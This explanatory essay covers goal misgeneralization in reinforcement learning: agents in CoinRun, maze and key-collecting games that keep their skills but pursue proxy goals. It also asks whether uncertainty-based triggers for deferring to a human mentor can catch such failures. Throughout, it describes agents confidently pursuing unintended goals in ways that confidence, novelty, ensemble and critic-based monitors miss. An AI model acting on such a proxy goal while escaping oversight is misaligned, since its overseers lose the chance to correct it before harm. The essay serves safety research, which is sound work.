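# Goal misgeneralization as a limit on agents that ask for help when uncertain

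## Why an agent can be confident and have the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a system, despite correct feedback during training, competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The unintended goal earned the same or nearly the same reward as the intended one during training, and the two lead to clearly different behavior only in situations that training left out. One natural safeguard is to have the system stop and ask a human when it is uncertain. How much this helps depends on how uncertainty is measured, because a system can have the wrong goal and show none of the usual signs of doubt.

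### From cows to coins

Image classifiers provide a simple example of the problem. Suppose every photograph labelled "cow" in a training set shows a cow standing on grass. A classifier could get every training label right by responding to either the grass or the animal, but the two approaches can give different answers for a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows in different settings through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels (water, beach and so on) did not include "cow", but all had confidences of 0.97 or more, so the scores gave no sign that it had missed the animal.

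A few photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the main experiment in the same work was controlled. It used images from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, so the species stayed the same across locations while the background changed. A classifier got 19% of the images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41% at new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the error rate still more than doubled at new locations.

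The same thing can happen to goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns observations into probabilities over actions) to increase total reward. For example, a video game might reward the agent only for touching a coin, which is against the right-hand wall in every training level. The intended goal is "get the coin". "Run to the right-hand wall" is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns about the same reward in training but not in some new situations.

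Moving the coin to a ledge halfway along creates a distribution shift, a change between the situations an agent trained on and the ones it meets later. It also creates a distinguishing situation, in which the two goals call for different actions (jumping for the ledge or running on). Langosco, Koch and colleagues built this game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and their agents generally ran past the coin. The reward was correct throughout, and the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles well.

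### What the training data leave open

Langosco and colleagues connect the coin game to underspecification, a term they take from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those predictors may behave differently on other data. Similarly, many solutions fit a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. D'Amour and colleagues, who acknowledge related earlier ideas such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity", tested for this by retraining a pipeline while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Scores on ordinary held-out data stayed level, but scores on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular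 behaviour, varied from run to run. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records.

The failure in the coin game is easily confused with one in which the training data favour the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have rested on information absent from the image, so the most accurate predictor for that dataset would have to use them. In the coin game, by contrast, the training data favoured neither goal, because a coin-seeking policy would have scored just as well as a wall-seeking one.

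*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one when the proxy relies on simpler features or yields reward more often. Running right is plausibly easier to learn than picking out a small coin and steering towards it.

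### Why more of the same data does not help

Bayes' theorem makes the argument exact. Let $D$ be the training data, $R$ the hypothesis that reward comes from the coin, and $R'$ the hypothesis that it comes from reaching the wall. In the standard form that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, present, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it, divided by a normalising constant. Write this out for both hypotheses and divide one by the other. The constant cancels:

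$$\frac{P(R\mid D)}{P(R'\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid R)}{P(D\mid R')}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(R')}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. In every training level both hypotheses predict the same reward at the same moment, so $P(D\mid R)=P(D\mid R')$ and the likelihood ratio is 1. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, however many training levels the agent sees.

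Suppose a learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the wall, since that hypothesis is simpler. After a million ordinary levels, the odds are still 9 to 1. In the next level, the coin is on a ledge, and the reward arrives at the ledge. If that outcome has a probability near 1 under the coin hypothesis and 1 in 100 under the wall hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is about 100, and the odds become about 11 to 1 in favour of the coin.

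No analysis of the original levels could have done this. A lemma in *Beyond Prediction* (2026) covers the general case. If two parameter values generate the same distribution of data, then any statistic computed from the data also has the same distribution under both.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what this means for systems that infer a reward function from demonstrations or human comparisons. Group together all the reward functions that would have produced the same data. Infinite data can identify the group and can never pick out a member. Often this is harmless, because every member of the group recommends the same behaviour. It stops being harmless when the environment changes, and a small example shows how. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance.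 A reward of 1 in either state averages to 1, and so does a reward of 3 in one state and −1 in the other. Many kinds of data reveal only the average. Now let the odds of landing in the two states shift to 90–10. The averages become 1 and 2.6, and the two reward functions disagree about how good the action is. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function that fits such data perfectly can assign the action any average value at all. (The proof needs rewards that depend on the state the agent lands in. Simpler reward functions lack this particular freedom.)

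The likelihood ratio will rarely be exactly 1. A careful Bayesian could exploit even a tiny difference: if each episode favoured the intended goal by a factor of 1.001, ten thousand episodes would favour it by about 22,000 to 1. Neural networks don't reliably do this. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of them. The training data contained the information that apples earn reward and shields by themselves earn none. But in longer episodes the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. The formula therefore describes the best any learner could do with the data, and a trained network can do worse.

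### What the usual triggers measure

Under uncertainty-triggered deference, an agent hands a decision to a mentor when some measure of its uncertainty passes a threshold. The mentor is a human or trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. The measure of uncertainty is called the trigger, and there are four main kinds.

- Action confidence looks at the policy's own probabilities over actions, for example through their entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero when one action has all the probability. It measures whether the policy is torn between actions.
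- A novelty detector scores how unlike the training data an input is, working either from the raw observation or from the network's internal features. It measures unfamiliarity, whether or not the unfamiliar thing bears on any goal.
- Ensemble disagreement compares several networks that went through the same training from different random starts. It measures how far their answers diverge on the input at hand.
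- A posterior over hypotheses keeps explicit probabilities for rival goals. The trigger is the extent to which goals with appreciable probability recommend different actions.

Action confidence is the cheapest of these and the one most exposed to the problem. A standard identity, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use for classifiers, shows why. Let $\Theta$ stand for the uncertain parameters of a model, and $q$ for the probabilities over them. Then

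$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[p(y\mid x,\Theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y\mid x,\Theta))\big]+\mathcal{I}(y;\Theta)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the output $y$. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each candidate model, and the last is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between candidates. In the example of the coin on the ledge, $q$ could give equal weight to a coin-seeker that is certain to jump and a wall-seeker that is certain to run on. Each has zero entropy by itself, but the mixture has one bit, all of it from disagreement. For a single trained network, $q$ puts all its weight on one setting of the parameters, so the disagreement term is zero. If that setting implements "run right", the policy can give running a probability of 0.98 beside the ledge, and the low entropy accurately measures the uncertainty of a wall-seeking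 policy.

High entropy can also mislead, because a policy with two equally good routes to the same coin is split between actions even though there is nothing worth asking about. Li and colleagues found both errors in image classifiers. The classifiers had high uncertainty on photographs containing several objects, although these came from the training distribution. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

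Novelty detectors don't depend on the policy's confidence, but those that read internal features depend on which features the network learned. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A feature-distance score separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier could tell cats from trucks without learning any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. A detector that reads raw pixels avoids this problem, but a new background may affect its score far more than a coin a few pixels wide.

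Ensembles restore the disagreement term if their members differ. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) tested this on classifiers trained with misleading cues. When colour perfectly predicted the label of handwritten digits, the members ended up fully confident and in full disagreement on virtually all test images. Their disagreement would have flagged almost every image, even though no single member showed any uncertainty. On a second dataset with a perfect cue, however, members agreed more as training went on. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that ensembles whose members converge on highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. Ten agents trained from different random seeds may likewise all run to the wall if inductive bias favours it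 strongly enough.

The likelihood argument supports only one trigger for asking for help, a posterior over goals. If ordinary levels never change the odds between the two goals, they never rule out the coin hypothesis, so the hypotheses still disagree at the ledge after any amount of training. Li and colleagues report what looks like the opposite. As familiar data accumulated, their posterior contracted and the detector got worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs. But that posterior covered only the last layer of a classifier, on top of fixed features, and they approximated it with a single Gaussian, so it could not include a rival explanation that needed other features. The odds between two goals stay constant only if both goals are among the hypotheses from the start, and nobody can simply list the hypotheses for a large neural network. Theorists have studied agents that do have such a list,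 including a pessimistic one that defers to a mentor.

### Noticing a disagreement and settling it

Knowing when you have the wrong goal involves two tasks. The first is to notice that two goals, both compatible with training, are best served by different actions in the current situation. This needs no further data, because an agent that holds both goals can work out which action would best serve each one at the ledge and compare them. The second task is to know which goal the designers intended. Underspecified training data cannot settle that, as the formula shows.

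An agent that defers to a mentor only has to notice when it needs help, since the mentor can tell it what to do. This makes deference attractive when better training data are unavailable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. It acknowledges that other assumptions may be necessary if no such situation is accessible before deployment, and cites work on asking for help as an example.

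Suppose an agent notices that a rival goal might be the intended one. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, $L$ the loss from acting on the wrong goal, and $c$ the loss from asking a question that settles the matter. The agent should ask when $pL>c$. If the odds are 9 to 1 against the rival goal, $p$ is 0.1, and the agent should ask whenever $L$ is more than ten times $c$. An agent that has stopped considering the rival goal acts as though $p$ were zero, so it never asks, however large $L$ is.

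For deference to work, then, three conditions have to hold.

Disagreement between goals can prompt a request for help only if a rival goal is represented somewhere in the agent or in whatever computes the trigger. The rival need not be the intended goal. In the coloured-digit experiment, the networks had learned little about the digits' shapes, but their disagreement would still have been a reason to ask. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several triggers in the coin game, and their analysis suggests that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin. If so, no threshold on those features could have picked out the misplaced coin.

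The agent must also ask for help before the harm occurs. With triggers based on action confidence, Trinh and colleagues' agent seldom asked when it reached the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the far wall, after the mistake. In a game this loses the agent a few points, but when an action is irreversible, asking afterwards can't help with that decision.

Finally, the mentor's answer must distinguish between the goals. A mentor who says "jump" at the edge of a pit helps the agent cross it but gives no information about the goal, because coin-seekers and wall-seekers both need to jump there. The likelihood ratio of that answer is 1, just like that of an ordinary training level. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies the corresponding problem for a learner that infers an agent's reward function by watching it act optimally.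 Some of the ambiguity is permanent but doesn't matter, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each changes no decision. The rest arises because the observed behaviour is optimal under several reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. A learner free to choose any environment can remove that part, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically. An agent that consults its mentor only at pits never sees an answer that separates the two goals, so its odds between them stay the same however often it asks.

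## Agents that ran past the coin

Since at least 2016, researchers had been discussing agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues were the first to produce such agents in experiments, using simple video games where an observer can see both how well an agent moves and where it is heading.

### The coin game

The coin game described earlier is a version of CoinRun, one of a set of games called Procgen whose levels are generated by a program. Layouts, obstacles and enemies vary between levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a sequence of moves. The agent starts at the left, sees only the pixels on the screen and has no memory of earlier frames. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

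The training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. During training, an action becomes more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. After training, the actor runs without the critic. In these agents, the two shared a large image-processing network but had separate outputs.

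The agents were tested on levels they had not trained on, with the coin at a random place within reach. They generally ran past the coin but sometimes touched it, which could have been an accident when it lay on their path. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin in the same spot. The real agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so seeing it had some effect on them, though not enough to make them go after it reliably.

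Training on a hundred thousand different Procgen levels taught the agents to deal with unfamiliar pits and enemies, but it didn't prevent this failure, because the coin was in the same place in every level. Adding even a few levels with the coin elsewhere made the failure much rarer. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in their coin and maze games if the inductive biases don't match what the designers intended, since the mapping from state to reward is underspecified in those games.

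### Cheese, gems and keys

In the first maze experiment, the agent was a mouse and the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

The word "ignored" does not fully describe the behavior of a related network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five region. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked, the network reached the cheese 71% of the time. Using only three distances, such as that from the fork to the cheese, they could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The network seems to have learned two goals and to have been more likely to pursue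 the cheese when it was close.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers laid out like the maze) at one layer of the network were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with values recorded in another maze. The network's most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

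This is a better starting point for a system that is supposed to ask for help than the coin game, where the analysis by Trinh and colleagues suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin. A monitor that read the cheese channels could in principle detect that the mouse was moving away from the cheese. But somebody would first have to suspect that the cheese mattered and find the channels.

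The second maze experiment removed position as a clue. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location, and then faced mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the only way to the gem led through the line). Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

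In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in smaller mazes and concluded that an apparent preference for colour over shape can depend on which part of the image data an agent uses. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so in training an agent can find a yellow line perfectly using either the red or the green grid alone. An agent that relies on the red grid can hardly detect a green line, and it goes to the gem when it has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these are the agents that chose the line. Which grid an agent ends up using is arbitrary. Across 100 agents that differed only in random seed, many preferred the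 green line and others the gem.

With a red line, as in the original experiment, most of the 100 agents preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the background textures favoured one grid over another, because the difference between red and green lines shrank on a black background. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line, so the choice of grid doesn't explain everything.

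Ten agents trained from different seeds would probably disagree about whether to choose the green line or the gem, so an ensemble that uses disagreement as its trigger would rightly ask for help. The agents would mostly agree when choosing between the red line and the gem, although the training data leave that choice just as open. An ensemble can also miss rare solutions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. An ensemble of ten drawn from those 512 would include it about 2% of the time.

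In Langosco and colleagues' last game, Keys and Chests, the proxy goal never perfectly matched the intended one, unlike in their other games. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying.

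### What the critic valued

An agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues ran two more tests on the CoinRun agent to find out which it was doing, and whether the coin affected the critic's value estimates at all.

The critic first evaluated 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

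The end wall was then made permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that followed those estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", even though both were trained on the same levels with the same correct reward.

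Later work makes it less surprising that the actor and critic differ. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents in Procgen with separate networks for the actor and critic. Compared with a shared network, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. Predicting reward often requires details of the particular level that aren't needed to choose a good action. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of their network, so this only partly explains the difference.

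The critic matters here because its estimate is an obvious candidate for a trigger: if the agent expects to do badly, it should ask. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built a robot controller that does this. It learns a function $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ that estimates the chance of eventually completing the task after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later success counting for less. The risk is then

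$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat{Q}(s,a)$$

and the robot hands control to a human when the risk passes a threshold. The user says how often the robot may interrupt, and the controller sets the threshold from the risks of states the robot has already visited. If the user allows requests in 1% of time steps, for instance, the threshold is the risk that only 1% of those states exceed.

This rule would fail at the coin if it relied on the CoinRun critic. The critic's value estimate rises as the agent nears the end of the level, so the apparent risk falls as the agent leaves the coin behind. This is an inference from the value estimates, since Langosco and colleagues did not test requests for help. Watching for conflict between actor and critic would not help either. They conflict at the permeable wall but not beside a misplaced coin, where the actor moves right and the critic assigns higher values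 further right.

Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near familiar states, and their robot also asks for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees about what to do. With both triggers active after training, the system completed every trial of a simulated peg insertion and a physical cable-routing task. The problem in those tasks was that the robot might fail to reach an agreed goal, and a low value estimate can warn of that. But if the critic has learned the wrong goal, its estimate is high when the agent is about to achieve that goal.

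### Defining a competent failure

The phrase "competently pursues the wrong goal" sounds open to interpretation, though nobody would say that a falling stone competently pursues the ground. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that would separate an agent with the wrong goal from one that had merely stopped working, and they based it on Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), *Agents and Devices*.

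We can compare two ways of predicting what a system does. One treats it as a device, a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal. A thrown stone's path is easier to predict from Newton's laws than by assuming the stone has a goal of reaching the ground. Either method works for a thermostat. A neural network that plays Go well is very complicated to describe as a device, but "it tries to win at Go" is a short description that predicts a lot of its behavior.

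Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the system saw and did. Average its probability over all candidate goals $R$, and separately over all candidate devices $d$, weighting each by a prior $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for its trajectories there.

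The term $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ must allow for mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and then average over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. Suppose a system with four possible moves takes nine steps, and each step has a single best move for any given goal. A goal for which all nine moves were best gives the trajectory a probability of 1/10. A goal for which only six were best gives it a probability of 1/22,680, so three moves that were not best are enough to make a goal a poor explanation.

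Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures for four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns below are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation. The last column gives the probability that the path came from an agent if agents and devices were equally likely beforehand.

| Path | Agent, $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | Device, $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of agent |
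|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition cleanly separates the second row, which is goal misgeneralization, from the third, which is a failure of capability. However, scripts generated these paths, with the second row imitating what the trained maze agents did. The table shows that the definition works on clear cases, but judging the trained agents themselves depends on watching them play, because the mixtures quickly require too much computation in a complex environment and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

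The definition can't serve as a trigger for asking for help, even where the calculation is feasible. Applying it requires knowing that the reward in the new environment is low, and therefore already knowing the intended goal. The agent half of the calculation does give a posterior over the goals a system might be pursuing, but ordinary CoinRun levels don't distinguish between the coin and the wall as its goal. An observer can tell which it is only on a level where the two are in different places, and by then the agent is already running past the coin.

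### Preferences that training never set

While each of these games has one or two surprises, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested agents on hundreds. Its agents, also trained with PPO, moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of these then trained on a second object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108 in the main analysis. Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, over 100 episodes. The tests also included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs.

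Training had rewarded each agent for reaching one object at a time. It did not specify which of two unfamiliar objects the agent should prefer, or require its preferences to be consistent. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one over the other. They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the favoured object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze, and excludes near-ties. If an agent preferred A to B and B to C, it usually preferred A to C as well.

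Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, the reverse of what the gem and the red line seemed to show. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that went mainly for red things. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest of those used in training.

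Agents also kept some preference for earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond and then a red cross, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent valued crosses much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the result considerably.

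Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the network, it simulates a list of ten numbers, $w$. An object's value is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where $\phi$ marks which features the object has and the matrix $S$ controls how readily each feature gains value and how much spills over to others. The method then adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent, as if training it to choose the goal object. An entropy term, weighted by $\tau$ (here a number rather than a trajectory), stops the goal's value from growing for ever. If there is no distracting object, a training stage that starts from $w_0$ and runs to completion ends at

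$$w=w_0+\frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi$$

In other words, training adds just enough to bring the goal's value to $1/\tau$, and divides the addition among the goal's features.

A simplified case shows why this produces both effects. In it, all features are equally easy to learn, there is no spillover, and the target value is 1. Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. The agent then trains on a red cross. Red already supplies 0.5, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 and gain 0.25 each. The agent ends up with 0.75 for red, 0.5 for diamond and 0.25 for cross. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Cross gets half of what it would have received without the first stage, because red already supplied half of the target.

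The fitted matrix also accounts for the exceptions. Starting from zero, it assigns about two-thirds of a red cross's value to its shape and 56% of a red diamond's value to its colour.

Brown and Young measured the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The method scored 0.151 across all 298 agents, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing and 0.204 for a version that used only the last training stage. A version that left out the order of the stages scored 0.153, so order matters less overall than the striking cases suggest. The method also worked for new kinds of training. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it scored 0.185 on agents trained in two, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

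Brown and Young used one network design, one kind of maze and one random seed per training history. The single seed is the most worrying limitation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek could change an agent's preference by changing only the seed. Brown and Young reply that their many similar training histories serve the same purpose as repeated seeds, which is reasonable for averages but less so for any one agent.

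The scores summarise which object an agent reached first. Even when they show coherent choices, they don't directly measure the agent's confidence, meaning the probabilities that its policy gave to individual actions. Suppose an agent picks the cross over the ring in 60 episodes out of 100. Its policy might have been close to evenly split at every fork, or the agent might have headed for the nearer object with near certainty each time, with the cross nearer in 60 mazes. An entropy trigger would fire constantly in the first case and never in the second, though the score would be the same.

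Coherent behavior makes the failure harder for an observer to spot. Brown and Young's agents typically left most objects alone, and an observer could notice an agent that never reaches anything. But when the agents did go after an object, it was usually one that an observer would expect from their other choices, so an observer who didn't know the intended goal would have had little reason to step in.

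## Asking a mentor for help in CoinRun

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin already has the skill to collect it, so a mentor would only have to redirect it at the right moment. Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent can recognise that moment, in what was to their knowledge the first study of asking for help under goal misgeneralization. They used the version of the game in which Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin.

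### One request, one step

The experiment used two policies, a weak agent and a mentor. The weak agent was trained with PPO on the ordinary levels. The mentor was trained on the test levels, where the coin can be anywhere, so it had learned to go to the coin.

At every time step of a test level, a trigger computed a score from the current situation. If the score passed a threshold, the mentor chose the action for that step, then control returned to the weak agent. The weak agent did not learn from the mentor's actions.

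Trinh and colleagues wanted triggers that someone could add to a finished agent without retraining it or seeing the test levels. They therefore set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores recorded in the training levels. If the threshold is the 10th percentile of the agent's confidence in training, the agent would have asked for help on 10% of training steps. If it also asks on 10% of steps in the test levels, moving the coin has not changed how often it asks, although it may have changed where.

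They ran the triggers on 1,000 seeds (the numbers from which the game generates its levels) and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. Varying the threshold gives a curve for each trigger. An agent that asks on every step earns the mentor's reward, so a trigger is only worth having if the agent earns more with it than with another trigger for the same number of requests.

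### Seven triggers

Five of the triggers used only the numbers from which the policy picks an action. The network gives each action $a$ a raw score $z_a$, known as a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The triggers summarise these numbers in different ways, for example by the largest probability, the largest logit or the entropy. Two policies can match on one of these measures and differ on another. A policy split evenly between two actions has a largest probability of 0.5 and an entropy of one bit. If it instead gives 0.5 to one action and divides the rest evenly among ten others, the largest probability is still 0.5, but the entropy is about 2.7 bits.

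Logits contain something that the probabilities lose. Taking logarithms for the top action gives

$$\log \max_a \pi(a\mid s)=\max_a z_a-\log\sum_b e^{z_b}$$

Adding 10 to every logit raises both terms on the right by 10, so the probabilities don't change. An image that lowers every logit by the same amount can therefore set off a trigger based on the largest logit, but not one based on probabilities. The coin can affect either trigger only if it changes the logits.

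The other two triggers were novelty detectors built with a method called Deep SVDD. It trains a network $\phi$ to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible around a centre $c$, and then scores a new input $x$ by its distance from that centre:

$$d(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-c\rVert$$

The familiar inputs came from the weak agent playing its training levels. One detector used the raw image, and the other used the weak agent's internal features.

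Trinh and colleagues compared all of these with an agent that asked for help at random. Its requests didn't depend on whether it needed help, so any useful trigger should outperform random asking at the same rate of requests.

### Requests that came after the coin

Every trigger did better than no help. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced the work by Trinh and colleagues, it answered "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, but said the methods had substantial weaknesses. The mentor plays these levels better than the agent does, though, so handing it some of the steps should help even if the steps are badly chosen. An improvement over no help therefore shows that the mentor is useful but is only weak evidence that the trigger chooses steps well.

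The more informative comparison is with asking at random, which did better than the five action-based triggers and about as well as the novelty detectors.

The action-based triggers mostly fired at the far wall, after the agent had passed the coin. This is unsurprising, because touching the coin beside the wall had always ended the level in training, so the agent had no practice at standing there with no coin and the level still going. The policy's entropy is low while there is room to run right, and it rises at the wall because the agent has no well-practised action to choose there. The triggers do respond to something real, namely that the agent has achieved its proxy goal and the level has not ended, but they respond too late.

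A late request is even less useful if the mentor takes control for only one step at a time. Suppose the agent is on flat ground to the right of the coin. The mentor moves it one place left on a fraction $p$ of steps, and the agent moves one place right on the rest. On average the agent moves $1-2p$ places to the right per step, so the mentor brings it closer to the coin only by controlling more than half of the steps. A trigger that fires only at the wall is worse still, because it stops firing once the mentor moves the agent away from the wall, and the agent runs straight back.

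Random asking spreads requests over the whole level. Some come before the agent reaches the coin, when one or two actions from the mentor may be enough to put the agent on the right ledge. This is probably why random asking beat the action-based triggers, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

### Could the agent see the coin?

To find out whether any trigger could have done much better, Trinh and colleagues trained two asking policies directly on the test levels, with the mentor available and the true reward. They call these policies "skylines" because they indicate what is achievable. They are not a practical remedy, since anyone with the test levels and the true reward could train the agent on those levels instead. One policy saw the raw image, and the other saw only the weak agent's features.

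| What the asking policy saw | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw raw images consistently asked for help when the coin was in the middle of a level, and never asked when there was no coin. So the image contains enough information to decide well when to ask, and a policy can act on that information in time.

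The policy that was given the agent's features instead tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin on them. Trinh and colleagues found that the coin was on a ledge in a sizable share of its training levels. Asking near ledges is therefore a sensible strategy for a policy that can't detect coins, because the mentor will sometimes lead it to one. They conclude that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If that is right, it also explains why the action-based triggers and the feature-based novelty detector did badly, since all of them work from the same features.

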